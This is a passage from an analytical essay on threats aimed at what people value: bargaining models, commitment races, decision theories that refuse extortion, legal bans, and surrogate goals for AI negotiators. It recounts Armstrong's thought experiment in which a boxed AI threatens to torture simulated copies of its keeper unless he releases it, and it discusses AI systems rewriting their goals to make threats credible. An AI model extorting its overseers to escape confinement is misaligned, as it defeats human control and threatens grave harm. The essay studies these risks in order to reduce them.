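Bob, by contrast, gets what he pays for if Alice keeps her word, because the animals don't suffer. His preferences are consistent, and he loses only because Alice has removed the option he liked best. A kidnapper can exploit parents because they love their child, but few people would say that this gives the parents a reason to think the child matters less.

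If animal suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, then Alice's ability to threaten Bob with it is no evidence that he is wrong. Some philosophers think values are only attitudes. Even if they are right, Bob would judge a change in his attitudes by his current ones, and ask what the change would do to the animals.

Whether Bob's caring about animals leaves them better off depends on how likely it is to lead to a threat that is carried out. In the earlier example, Bob spares 1,000 animals by spending his resources on them. Suppose that because he cares, there is some chance that Alice will threaten to breed 10,000 animals in misery, he will refuse, and she will carry out the threat. If the chance is 5%, his caring leads to an average of 500 more suffering animals but spares 1,000, so the animals are still better off. If the chance is above 10%, they would be better off if Alice had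 never had a reason to threaten him. Bob would then have good reason to change how he pursues his values, for example by keeping them secret, but no reason to think that the animals' suffering matters less.

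## Why the threatened harm might be suffering

Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob happens to care about them. If he cared most about old buildings, she would threaten buildings. Anyone who expects coercers to threaten suffering in particular has to explain why so many threats would end up there. The argument has four premises:

- The target, or the principal it acts for, strongly disvalues suffering.
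- The coercer can find this out.
- Suffering takes few resources to create compared with other things the target disvalues.
- The coercer doesn't mind suffering enough to refrain from causing it.

A coercer usually does best by threatening the harm its target disvalues most per unit of resources required. If all four premises are true, that harm is suffering.

None of the premises requires the coercer to be cruel. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether anyone suffers, so it would threaten torture only if Bob's reaction could get it more paperclips. Cruelty would make it a worse coercer, because Bob would doubt that giving in could stop it from torturing people.

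All four premises also have to be true of the same two parties at once. The coercer has to be nearly indifferent to suffering and the target has to abhor it, so two paperclip maximizers would have no reason to threaten each other with suffering.

### Armstrong's confined AI

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 thought experiment, posted on LessWrong, is an early example of such a threat. An AI confined to a "box" can only exchange text with its keeper, Dave, who is able to release it. It tells him that unless he does, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each for what will feel like a thousand years. It adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and torture only those that refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

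Each copy has the same memories and experiences as Dave, so Dave can't tell from them whether he is the original. If there are three million copies, he may think he has only about one chance in three million of being the original, which gives him a selfish reason to obey. One reader objected that a copy's decision means nothing because a copy can't release anything, but under the AI's rule, that decision still determines whether the AI tortures the copy.

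The threat doesn't depend on this puzzle. Suppose the AI threatens to create three million strangers, none of whom share Dave's memories, and make them suffer. Dave can be sure he isn't one of them, but the threat still puts pressure on him if he cares what happens to strangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of problems that rapid AI progress could bring, describes both versions. A bad actor could threaten a simulation of the target or the target's loved ones, or could create new digital beings and make them suffer.

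Using strangers also avoids an objection from several of Armstrong's readers, who doubted that an AI could reconstruct Dave's mind from a short conversation. One compared it to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. Strangers avoid this problem because they don't have to resemble anyone. They would still have to be conscious, and nobody knows whether a simulated person would be. If Dave thinks there is a 10% chance that simulated people can suffer, he will count three million of them as 300,000.

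The AI also needs enough computing power to run the simulations, but it doesn't need access to anything else. The Alignment Forum uses Nick Bostrom's term "mindcrime" for the mistreatment of a computation that has moral value, and notes that this kind of catastrophe can happen without the AI affecting anything outside its box. Confining an AI so that it can't seize things therefore doesn't stop it from making this threat, as long as it can send a message.

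Dave may still refuse, because the AI is asking for so much. The threatened torture totals three billion years, a thousand for each of three million people, but releasing a hostile AI could kill eight billion people. The threat is also evidence that the AI is hostile. One reader observed that if Dave could trust the AI's word, a well-meaning AI would promise to behave well after its release. The AI might do better to ask for something that looks minor, such as an internet connection. Dave could also switch the machine off before the torture began, although another reader replied that the AI could threaten to carry out the torture later if it escaped some other way.

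### Giving an AI human values

Dave cares about strangers because he is a fairly ordinary human being, but an AI might not care about them. If an AI wanted only paperclips, a coercer would threaten its paperclips, and nobody would suffer as a result. The premise that the target disvalues suffering is most plausible for AI systems that act for people or that developers have successfully given human values. Much work on AI safety aims to produce such systems.

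Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an essay last updated in 2017, explains why successfully giving an AI human values could be dangerous. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose programmers could write down V, a function that scores every possible outcome as human values would, and build an AI that acts on V. Because the AI would judge each threat by how far the threatened outcome would lower V, the most effective threat would be the outcome with the lowest score, which is also the worst by human standards. Unless the AI is immune to extortion, building it gives coercers a reason to threaten that outcome, and so makes it more likely.

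A coercer with limited resources wouldn't threaten the worst outcome if creating it took a galaxy's resources. But V also ranks the outcomes the coercer can create, so Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to those too.

Extortion is only one of the dangers that concern Yudkowsky. An AI that maximizes V differs from one that minimizes V by a single minus sign, so a small error could turn the first into the second. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is similarly close to one that gets −34, and engineers accept this and just try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks this may be the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction risks, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, since most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill people. Designers can therefore try to stay far away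 from those designs, and Yudkowsky thinks they should, even if the probability of such fates is already tiny.

One way to do this is to add a decoy to the AI's goals, but Yudkowsky finds this faulty in its simplest form. For early systems, he prefers never giving the AI a full description of human values, and above all leaving out what people dislike more than death. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every effect that its operators had not approved in advance. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's goal would then not lead it to torture, because the goal would not distinguish torture from death.

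An AI like this would also be harder to extort. If it cares only about the effects of its own actions, like a person whose only concern is never to mistreat an animal himself, Alice can't sway it by threatening to cause harm on her own land. If it cares about what others do but treats no fate as worse than death, threatening torture gives her no more leverage than threatening to kill. She might still choose torture if she could simulate it at home, since killing would require her to reach her victims. She could also direct her threat at the AI's operators, who distinguish between death and torture and may control the resources she wants.

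In comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the essay, readers object that such an AI would be indifferent if it had to choose between everyone dying and everyone suffering a fate worse than death. They also object that it would refuse to let a severely ill person die, even one who begged for death.

The other objection is that learning what people value also reveals what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. For example, to find out whether someone values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that with being in pain. The reader asked whether the AI should avoid producing this information, produce it without storing it, or whether the problem was still open.

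Yudkowsky's shared label answers part of this objection, because an AI can learn that a headache is worse than no headache without learning anything about fates worse than death. But if it learns that people think two days of agony are worse than one, it may be able to extrapolate to a thousand years, unless something in its design stops the scale at death. Yudkowsky admits that an AI might end up identifying V anyway, and concludes that early systems shouldn't try to learn human values in general.

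But knowing what people dread is different from caring about it. An AI trained on human writing will read many descriptions of torture whatever its designers intend, but it can be extorted with threats of torture only if it would act to prevent torture. Those descriptions are more useful to an AI that wants to make threats.

This also makes it easy for a coercer to find out that people disvalue suffering, since they have said so in laws, novels and religious accounts of hell. Bob's concern for animals is harder to guess, and he could hide it. But then nobody could offer to free caged birds for a fee either, because moral trade depends on the same information. A coercer only needs to know that Bob would pay more to prevent a particular kind of suffering than it would cost to threaten it, not exactly what he values.

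### What suffering costs to create

Some harms are easier to threaten than suffering. A devout target, for example, might dread blasphemy, which requires no resources. Someone who wants to preserve nature might dread the extinction of a species, but a coercer could cause this only by reaching the places where the species lives. Suffering is unusual because so many people abhor it and a coercer can create more of it anywhere, as long as resources last. If simulated beings can suffer, a coercer who has written the program for one can run a million copies without designing anything new.

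Factory farms keep many chickens in poor conditions because it saves money. If chickens feel pain and fear, which is likely according to Forethought's essay, misery can take fewer resources to produce than comfort.

Alice's leverage also depends on the ratio R, the number of units Bob would have to spend to make up for the suffering Alice causes with one unit. Carl Shulman's 2012 essay "Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?" considers what this ratio might be with very advanced technology. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman with the terms "hedonium", for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", for resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible. Let H be the units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule of energy, and D the units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. By default, Shulman expects H to equal D.

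The worst pains people can feel seem much stronger than the best pleasures, but Shulman attributes this to evolution. An animal that dies of an injury loses all its future chances to reproduce, while mating once gives it only one chance, so natural selection may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Someone designing a mind from scratch wouldn't be bound by this history and could build one capable of much greater pleasure.

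If Shulman is right, and Bob gives equal weight to pleasure and pain, then R is 1 and Alice's threat gains her nothing in Nash's model. This would undercut the premise about cost, at least for classical utilitarians.

Knutsson (2017) replies that it isn't clear what Shulman's units are. Nobody could compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride by counting "fearons" and "pridons" per joule without knowing what counts as one of each. A common proposal is that a unit is the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that someone can notice, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a fish, let alone for hardware nobody has invented. A machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might also strike people as cheating, because it might not seem to suffer very severely.

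Knutsson adds that efficient dolorium need not produce intense pain, since it might reach its total by creating many mild pains instead of a few terrible ones. Shulman's comparison also leaves out what it takes to design and build the machinery, and machinery for pain may be cheaper or easier to make than machinery for pleasure.

Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, asks what justifies assuming that pleasure and suffering are symmetrical. On some views, dating back to Epicurus, the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain, so no pleasure could match the worst suffering. Vinding also argues that even if the best pleasure and the worst suffering were equally intense, happiness still might not make up for suffering, because a being in agony needs help, while nobody is harmed when a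 happy being fails to come into existence. And if extreme pain helped animals compete in the past, it may also be useful to beings that compete in the future.

The disagreement about units makes Shulman's claim very hard to test, but it doesn't protect Bob, because Alice only needs to know what trades he would accept. If he thinks one unit of pain is as bad as ten units of pleasure are good, R is 10 even if H equals D, and 30 if pleasure takes three times as many resources to produce as pain once the machinery is included.

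Shulman's symmetry is also a claim about the best possible technology. Until someone invents hedonium, Bob has to offset suffering with pleasure in the animals and people that exist, and Shulman accepts that evolution may have given them stronger pains than pleasures. So for a long time suffering may take fewer resources to create than pleasure, even if Shulman is right about the best possible technology.

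### A coercer who dislikes suffering

A coercer can dislike suffering and still threaten it. Suppose Alice would use 5 units of resources to carry out her threat, and Bob rates the harm at 200. If she minds the suffering a tenth as much as he does, the harm is as bad for her as losing another 20 units, so c rises from 5 to 25. In Nash's model, her threat then raises her share by (200 − 25)/2 = 87.5 units, compared with 97.5 if she didn't mind the suffering at all. The threat would become useless only if her distaste reached 195 units, almost as much as Bob's.

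Her distaste matters more when she makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and may have to carry out her threat. If she demands 30 units and has bound herself to act, she gains on average only if the chance that Bob gives in is above about 14% when c is 5, as before, or about 45% when c is 25. A fairly mild dislike of cruelty therefore triples the success rate she needs.

Many people would refuse to threaten torture no matter what they stood to gain. Their refusal protects targets only if everyone capable of making the threat would also refuse, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that threats against digital beings could transfer power to whoever is most willing and able to make them credibly. Someone who would never personally torture anyone might also delegate it to a machine that lacks this reluctance, and an advanced AI might be able to change its own values to remove its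 reluctance.

The argument needs both a target that cares about suffering and a coercer willing to threaten it. If all developers gave their AI systems humane values, many systems would be worth threatening with suffering, but few would be willing to make the threat. If all of them failed, there might be many willing coercers, but the only targets that cared about suffering would be people, whose resources a powerful AI might take without threatening them. The argument is most worrying when some developers succeed and others fail, because AI systems that care about suffering would then have to deal with systems willing to threaten it.

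### How much of the future threats could destroy

The table shows whether, according to Forethought's essay, a future with some carried-out threats would still be "mostly great" under each way of adding up good and bad. A mostly great future achieves most of the value it could have achieved.

| How the moral view counts good and bad | Result if some threats are carried out |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, which applies after subtracting bad from good. Bad doesn't weigh heavily. | A mostly great future is likely |
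| The same, but bad weighs heavily | A mostly great future is unlikely |
| Good has an upper limit and bad counts separately, with a limit at least as large | The future is probably worth nothing overall, or less |
| Good has an upper limit and bad counts separately, with no limit or a much larger one | The future is probably worse than nothing |
| Value has no upper limit, and bad doesn't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
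| Value has no upper limit, and bad weighs heavily | A mostly great future is unlikely |

The fifth row is uncertain for a different reason. On a view with no upper limit, a future is mostly great only if most resources go to what that view values. Forethought thinks this is unlikely when the other views have no upper limit either. Preventing threats would therefore restore the prospect of a mostly great future on views with an upper limit, but might not on views without one.

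In one of the essay's examples, people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can. The future then loses only 2 percentage points of its value if good and bad weigh equally, but it is worse than nothing if bad weighs 100 times as much as good. Threats could therefore make some futures worse than extinction, according to the essay.

These figures assume that the share of resources is the same whichever moral view is right, but the share may be smaller when a coercer can cause a great deal of disvalue with few resources. Suppose Alice demands 10 units from Bob, who thinks it 50% likely that she will act, so she has to threaten a harm that he rates at just over 20. She has to threaten to use just over 20 units if R is 1, but only just over 0.2 units if R is 100. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he suffers a harm of about 20 in both cases. The future under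 a view that weighs suffering heavily may therefore be less bleak than the 1% example implies.

But when R is 100, Alice also has much less reason not to make a threat. Few coercers would risk 20 units to gain 10, while almost any would risk 0.2. Targets who weigh suffering heavily may therefore face many more threats, each using fewer resources. The total damage would depend on how often targets refuse and coercers carry out their threats.

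## Why threats get carried out, and what refusing to give in changes

Suppose Alice has demanded 10 units and Bob has refused. If she now mistreats the animals, she will lose 5 units and gain nothing, because Bob has already made his choice. A coercer who thought only about what to do next would back down. Targets would know this and always refuse, so nobody would bother to make threats.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks the same question about war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 units. The first would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 15. War is worth 60 − 15 = 45 units to the first country and 40 − 15 = 25 to the second, so both would prefer any division that gives the first country between 45 and 75 to war. Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. First,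 each has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Second, sometimes neither can credibly promise to keep to a settlement. Both reasons also apply to threats.

### One refusal in five

Suppose Alice binds herself to carry out her threat against anyone who refuses, and then threatens 1,000 people like Bob. Four in five give her 10 units, and she loses 5 units each time someone refuses. She gains an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 units per threat, or 7,000 in total, and mistreats animals 200 times. If each target rates the harm they were threatened with as a loss of 200 units, the targets lose 8,000 units in payments and the equivalent of 40,000 in harm.

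Alice may regret each of the 200 refusals, but she still does better than if she had never bound herself, because fewer people would pay if she could back down.

She could avoid refusals by demanding less. Suppose the sceptics who refuse think there is only a 2% chance that she will act, so they would pay at most 0.02 × 200 = 4 units. If she demanded 4 from everyone, everyone would pay, but she would earn only 4 units per threat instead of 7. She and the sceptics would both prefer a payment of 4 to what actually happens, but if she lowered her demand for anyone who claimed to be a sceptic, everyone would claim to be one.

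This is Fearon's first reason. The sceptics have also misjudged Alice. She would like to prove that she has bound herself, but telling them so doesn't help, because a bluffer would say the same.

Fearon's second reason applies when Bob expects paying to weaken his position later. His 10 units might pay for Alice's next threat, and she may have no way to commit to not using them for that. Some concessions are also hard to divide. The keeper of Stuart Armstrong's confined AI can't release half of it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives the example of two countries that both want a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser may fight unless something binds them to accept the result.

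Reputation gives both sides a reason to hold firm. A coercer with many targets may gain by punishing one where the others can see it. Bob may have an audience too, like a government that never pays ransoms to discourage kidnappers. If Alice and Bob both care more about their audiences than about this dispute, he will refuse to give in and she will carry out the threat.

A coercer who enjoys the target's distress also has less reason to back down. If Alice gains 2 units of satisfaction from it, carrying out the threat leaves her only 3 units worse off. Clifton warns that training could produce spite in AI systems by rewarding them for doing better than their opponents, because an agent can raise its relative score by harming a rival, even if it also loses something.

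### Commitment races

Sometimes both sides bind themselves before either knows what the other has done. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, ignoring how a situation came about, have a strong incentive to commit as early as possible. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

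The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has done the same.

Suppose two AI systems have 100 units to divide. Each can wait and negotiate, or can bind itself now to demand 90 and fight if it doesn't get them. If both wait, each gets 50. If only one binds itself, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both do, they fight and each loses 50. An AI that thinks the other is less than 40% likely to bind itself expects to do better by binding itself than by waiting. If both think this, both bind themselves and they fight.

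An agent can also get into such a fight by trying to protect itself. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One treats any demand above a party's share under the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

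The difference between the two rules can be small. In the earlier example where Bob's utility is the square root of what he receives, Nash's solution gives Alice about 67 of the 100 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 62. If she has committed to the first and Bob to the second, they will fight over about 5 units.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and think longer before committing. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit if everyone waited, but each would benefit from committing earlier, when it knows less. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are rare among people. He answers that an AI may be able to make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. As an example of a threat that a person couldn't commit to, he describes a friend who, as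 a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify far more work on them.

### Machines that cannot back down

People have trouble proving their commitments because nobody else can see what they intend, but a computer program may be easier to check. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggest that AI agents could act as commitment devices. Other parties could in theory read an agent's code or run it on test cases. Bob could then check whether Alice's agent would mistreat the animals if he refused. So far these methods of mutual inspection have had no practical use, and the neural networks behind current AI systems are much harder to read than ordinary code.

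The same ability helps honest parties, because an AI could prove that it will erase a secret after using it, which no person can do. But the ability would also make ransomware more effective, because a gang that can prove it will restore the files gives victims a better reason to pay.

Clifton points out that perfect commitment and disclosure might remove some causes of conflict, while small improvements could make conflict worse by encouraging people to commit to threats more often. In the earlier example, if every target thinks Alice is less than 5% likely to act, nobody pays 10 units, and she has no reason to make threats. If better technology convinces four in five of them that the chance is above 5%, each threat earns her 7 units on average, and a fifth of her threats end in harm. If it convinces everyone, everyone pays and she harms no animals, but she would probably then raise her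 demand, and some targets would start refusing again.

A threat is also less credible if a person can call it off. Hammond and colleagues note that this gives coercers a reason to hand decisions to machines. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Once it was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it.

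A machine like this also carries out threats by mistake. If Alice's system misreads one payment in a hundred as a refusal, it will carry out the threat against 8 of the 800 people who pay her. Leaving a person in charge may not help much. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it.

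### The case for refusing

One defence is for Bob to resolve never to give in to threats, while still accepting trades that benefit both sides. In the 2010 LessWrong exchange about extortion, Yudkowsky wrote that this was obviously the right answer but that he wasn't sure how to derive it.

By the usual reasoning, Bob should pay. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects from now on. If Bob believes Alice's threat, refusing will probably lead to a harm he rates at 200, and paying will cost him 10.

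Two other theories lead to a different answer. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in. Under functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and picks the output that would lead to the best results, including through its influence on anyone who predicts it. Suppose Alice can predict what Bob will do. If he would give in, she threatens him and he loses 10 units. If he would refuse, she would only lose 5 by threatening him, so she leaves him alone and he loses nothing. Bob should therefore refuse under both theories.

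The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the same policy in 1984. He imagined two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and uses it to make the other work for him. The second man turns himself into someone who always ignores threats, and his slavery ends because threatening him no longer achieves anything. But the first man forgets the change and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The second man ignores him, and they both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one, because doing so was disastrous for the man and better for nobody.

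Supporters of functional decision theory reject this distinction. They say that the man escaped slavery only because he really would refuse, so a theory that recommends the disposition shouldn't condemn the act. Most academic philosophers have not accepted their account. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published report by a philosophy journal's referee on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, explains why and argues that the theory is wrong.

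The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent who follows causal decision theory can also see the benefit of a policy in advance and commit to it. If Bob binds himself to refuse before anyone threatens him, the theories agree. They disagree about what he should do if he had never considered such threats before Alice's message arrived.

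### A refuser has to be believed

Refusing protects Bob only if coercers know he will refuse. Suppose Alice might threaten him because she wrongly expects him to pay. If the chance of this is 5%, which equals his critical risk, he loses 0.05 × 200 = 10 units on average by refusing, the same as by paying. If the chance is higher, he would do better to pay.

If Alice instead threatened to destroy 12 units of Bob's property, refusing would be better for him unless she made this mistake more than 83% of the time. So the policy is riskiest against value-targeted threats, where Bob has the most to lose if she doubts him.

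Alice has reason to doubt him, because people who would pay if threatened can also claim to be refusers. If half of those who make the claim are bluffing, threatening all of them earns her an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units per threat, so she will do it. She then carries out her threats to the honest refusers, because the bluffers made threatening everyone worthwhile. Code that others can inspect would help here too, since Bob's AI could prove to Alice that it won't pay.

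When coercers can't tell refusers from everyone else, a few more refusers make things worse. The table shows what happens if Alice can threaten 1,000 people and does so only when she expects to gain from it.

| Share of people who would refuse | Alice's average gain per threat | Number of times she carries out the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 7 | 200 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 500 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 650 |
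| 70% | −0.5 | 0, because she makes no threats |

Persuading half the population to refuse to give in to threats increases the harm, unless those people can prove they will refuse. The threats stop once more than two thirds refuse. People therefore have a reason to adopt the policy together and publicly, and to be cautious about recommending it to one AI system at a time.

### Coercers who threaten anyway

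Some coercers will commit to carrying out their threats before they learn anything about Bob. If Alice's system sends its threats automatically and carries out every one that fails, Bob's policy can't deter it. He can only choose between handing over 10 units and watching the harm happen. If he gives in, coercers will learn that committing first works against people like him.

Bob can soften his refusal without making threats profitable. Alice gains 10 units if he pays and loses 5 if he doesn't, so she breaks even when he pays one time in three. If he commits to paying with a probability just below that, using a lottery she can't influence, threatening him loses her money on average. A coercer who looks ahead will leave him alone. If a coercer has already bound herself to carry out her threat, Bob at least saves the animals almost a third of the time. If Alice demands 95 units instead of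 10, he has to lower the probability to just below 5%.

The same idea works in ordinary bargaining. If two people are dividing $10 and one demands $6, the other can agree with a probability just below five in six, so that the demand brings in slightly less on average than the fair $5. DiGiovanni calls this kind of rule the Fair Policy, but doubts that it ends the danger. The policy relies on Alice observing it and choosing her best response. But Bob adopted it without waiting to see Alice's policy, so that she couldn't exploit him, and she can reason the same way. If she thinks most targets will comply with a fixed demand, she has a reason to make one without finding out whether Bob is one of them.

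Bob could also refuse to read any messages from Alice. If she knows this, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But he will miss her genuine offers too, and if her system is already running, he will lose the chance to give in. Refusing to read her messages is itself an early commitment, so he is still racing Alice to commit first.

A harder case is a coercer who changes what she wants. Suppose Alice alters herself so that she enjoys mistreating animals, and the pleasure is worth 3 units more to her than the cost. She will now do it even if Bob refuses to pay, and she needs no other commitment because she gains from carrying out the threat. If Bob pays her 4 units to stop, they both do better than if he does nothing, so her proposal looks like a mutually beneficial trade. An AI that can rewrite its own goals might do this much more easily than a person could.

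If Bob wants to accept only genuine trades, he has to ask why she has this taste, and as a contributor to the 2010 exchange noted, the answer may lie far in the past. He should refuse if she acquired it in order to get paid, and pay if she would have had it anyway. If he can't tell, paying nobody leaves animals with people who were always cruel and whom he could have stopped for 4 units each, while paying everyone gives others a reason to acquire the taste. His 100 units would buy off 25 people, and anyone who came later would keep mistreating animals and really enjoy it.

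### Threats that prevent wrongs

Some threats are worth giving in to, such as a state's threat to imprison thieves. Suppose a thief would gain 10 units from a theft and lose 50 from prison, and the state would lose 5 by imprisoning him. Once the theft has happened, punishing him gains the state nothing directly, just as Alice gains nothing by mistreating the animals after Bob has refused. The state wouldn't imprison him if it weren't trying to influence people, so prison counts as a threat under the no-influence baseline.

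If thieves adopted Bob's policy of ignoring every threat and the state could tell, it would have to imprison all of them or give up. Agents with this policy are safe from blackmail, but nobody can deter them from anything. If Alice adopted it too, Bob could not stop her by threatening to wreck her machinery.

He could make an exception for threats that only require him not to wrong other people. Parfit also thought people might confine themselves to defensive threats, though he expected some to be tempted to go further. The exception works if everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong. But Alice may think her animals are her own business and that Bob is the aggressor if he threatens her machinery. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because each had resolved to punish only bullies, but they defined bullying differently.

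### Laws against threats

People who disagree about who wronged whom can usually go to court. A court could also make Alice's threats unprofitable by fining her. Each threat earns her 7 units on average, and she carries out one in five. If she were fined every time she carried one out, the fine would have to be more than 35 units. If she were instead fined for making threats, and caught one time in ten, it would have to be more than 70. But Bob may not report her, because she might do the harm if he did.

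The law could instead forbid the target, Bob, to pay. If he couldn't hide a payment, Alice would know that he would refuse, and he wouldn't need to prove anything about his character. But if a coercer made the threat anyway, the law would stop Bob from saving the animals.

Any such law has to define a threat, and no legal system has yet done so in a way that covers threats against what people value. A government could avoid the problem by banning the harm itself. This works for torture, which nearly everyone abhors, but less well for everything that somebody abhors, because that would include eating meat, blasphemy and cutting down forests, and Alice would reasonably object to a ban on whatever Bob disliked.

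Forethought doubts that everyone could agree to a legal system that reliably prevented value-destroying threats, or that such a system would last. Threats are therefore a worry even in a future with working laws. Agreement is hard because the parties least exposed to threats have the least to gain from a ban. It would be easiest to reach early, before anyone knew who would later be strong enough to make threats. The ban might then fail because some party became strong enough to ignore it. Enforcers would also face Alice's problem, since punishing an offender uses up resources and can't undo the offence. A state solves this by building a reputation and paying officials to punish offenders. Independent powers in different star systems might find that much harder.

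Forethought also expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. Such contracts would let the parties bind themselves to obey a ban, even if one of them later grew strong. But Alice could use the same technology to bind herself to a threat, so it matters whether the ban comes before she does so.

Hammond and colleagues recommend restricting what AI systems can commit to and where people can deploy them. Lawmakers in the United States have already tried to keep AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Hammond and colleagues also suggest giving each AI agent a unique identifier, so that others can learn how it has behaved. A coercer could use an identifier to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept its own losses from causing the harm each time and escape punishment. They think this will often be less viable than building a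 reputation for honesty.

### Whether very capable agents would avoid all this

One view is that carried-out threats are a mistake that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't make, because both sides would prefer a settlement and such agents should be able to find one. Clifton describes tools for this that people lack. Two AI systems could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. If each side also knew that the other refused unfair demands, neither would have a reason to make any.

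The opposing view distinguishes a choice that turns out badly from one that was unwise when it was made. Alice's threats are profitable even though one in five ends in a loss for everyone. Greater intelligence would help her estimate the odds, but if the odds favour threatening, she will still threaten. DiGiovanni adds that agents can share a decision theory and still act differently because they start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. Updateless agents can still end up in a commitment race, because each has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's. This puts them back in a game of Chicken where neither can see what the other is doing.

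Proposed solutions tend to run into the same difficulty. In one of Yudkowsky's, each side starts from the division it thinks is fair, then makes further offers, each worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other side. The two can meet at an outcome that wastes a little but avoids a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni imagines a paperclip maximizer that expects a humane AI to back down. The maximizer may reject the procedure, because once the humane AI knows they won't fight, it has a reason to demand more. The humane AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

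*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, proposed a simpler solution, in which an agent avoids the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

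The two views are closer than they look, because DiGiovanni also expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects mainly to arguments that treat this as certain. The tools the optimists rely on take time and skill to build, and agents may face serious threats before those tools are ready. Clifton thinks the early period of advanced AI could be especially dangerous, because systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or foresee the consequences of their own commitments. A system that stopped to make itself more transparent might also fall behind its rivals.

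## Redirecting threats toward something harmless

As long as some targets refuse and some coercers have bound themselves to act, some threats will be carried out. A surrogate goal can redirect these threats toward something harmless. Bob gives the AI system that bargains for him an extra goal that means nothing to him, and the AI takes threats against that goal as seriously as threats against animals. If Alice threatens the extra goal and the AI refuses, she carries out her threat but hurts nobody.

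In Baumann's example, the extra goal is to prevent a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres from existing. If the 1,000 people Alice threatened in the earlier example had all given their AI systems this goal, she would still collect 8,000 units and carry out 200 threats, but the threats would produce 200 useless spheres instead of harm that the targets rate at 40,000 units. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals would neither save the targets money nor reduce Alice's gains, and suggests combining them with other defences.

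The method works because Alice mistreats animals only to influence Bob. If he objected to platinum spheres instead, she would have the same reason to make spheres. Sadists would not switch, because they want the suffering itself. Neither would a farmer who keeps animals in poor conditions to save money, or a robber who only wants Bob's goods. Surrogate goals therefore help against threats, but not against suffering that has other causes.

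Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change what they care about, though he wonders whether the fury some people feel when others burn flags or holy books works like a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion. Designers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start.

### What a surrogate goal has to get right

The AI should not waste Bob's resources on spheres when nobody is threatening him. Baumann chose one exact size because such spheres hardly ever exist, and a designer could pick an even rarer object by also specifying a temperature or a complicated shape. Alternatively, the AI could disvalue a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. The AI would then have to distinguish threats from trades, which brings back the difficulties with baselines.

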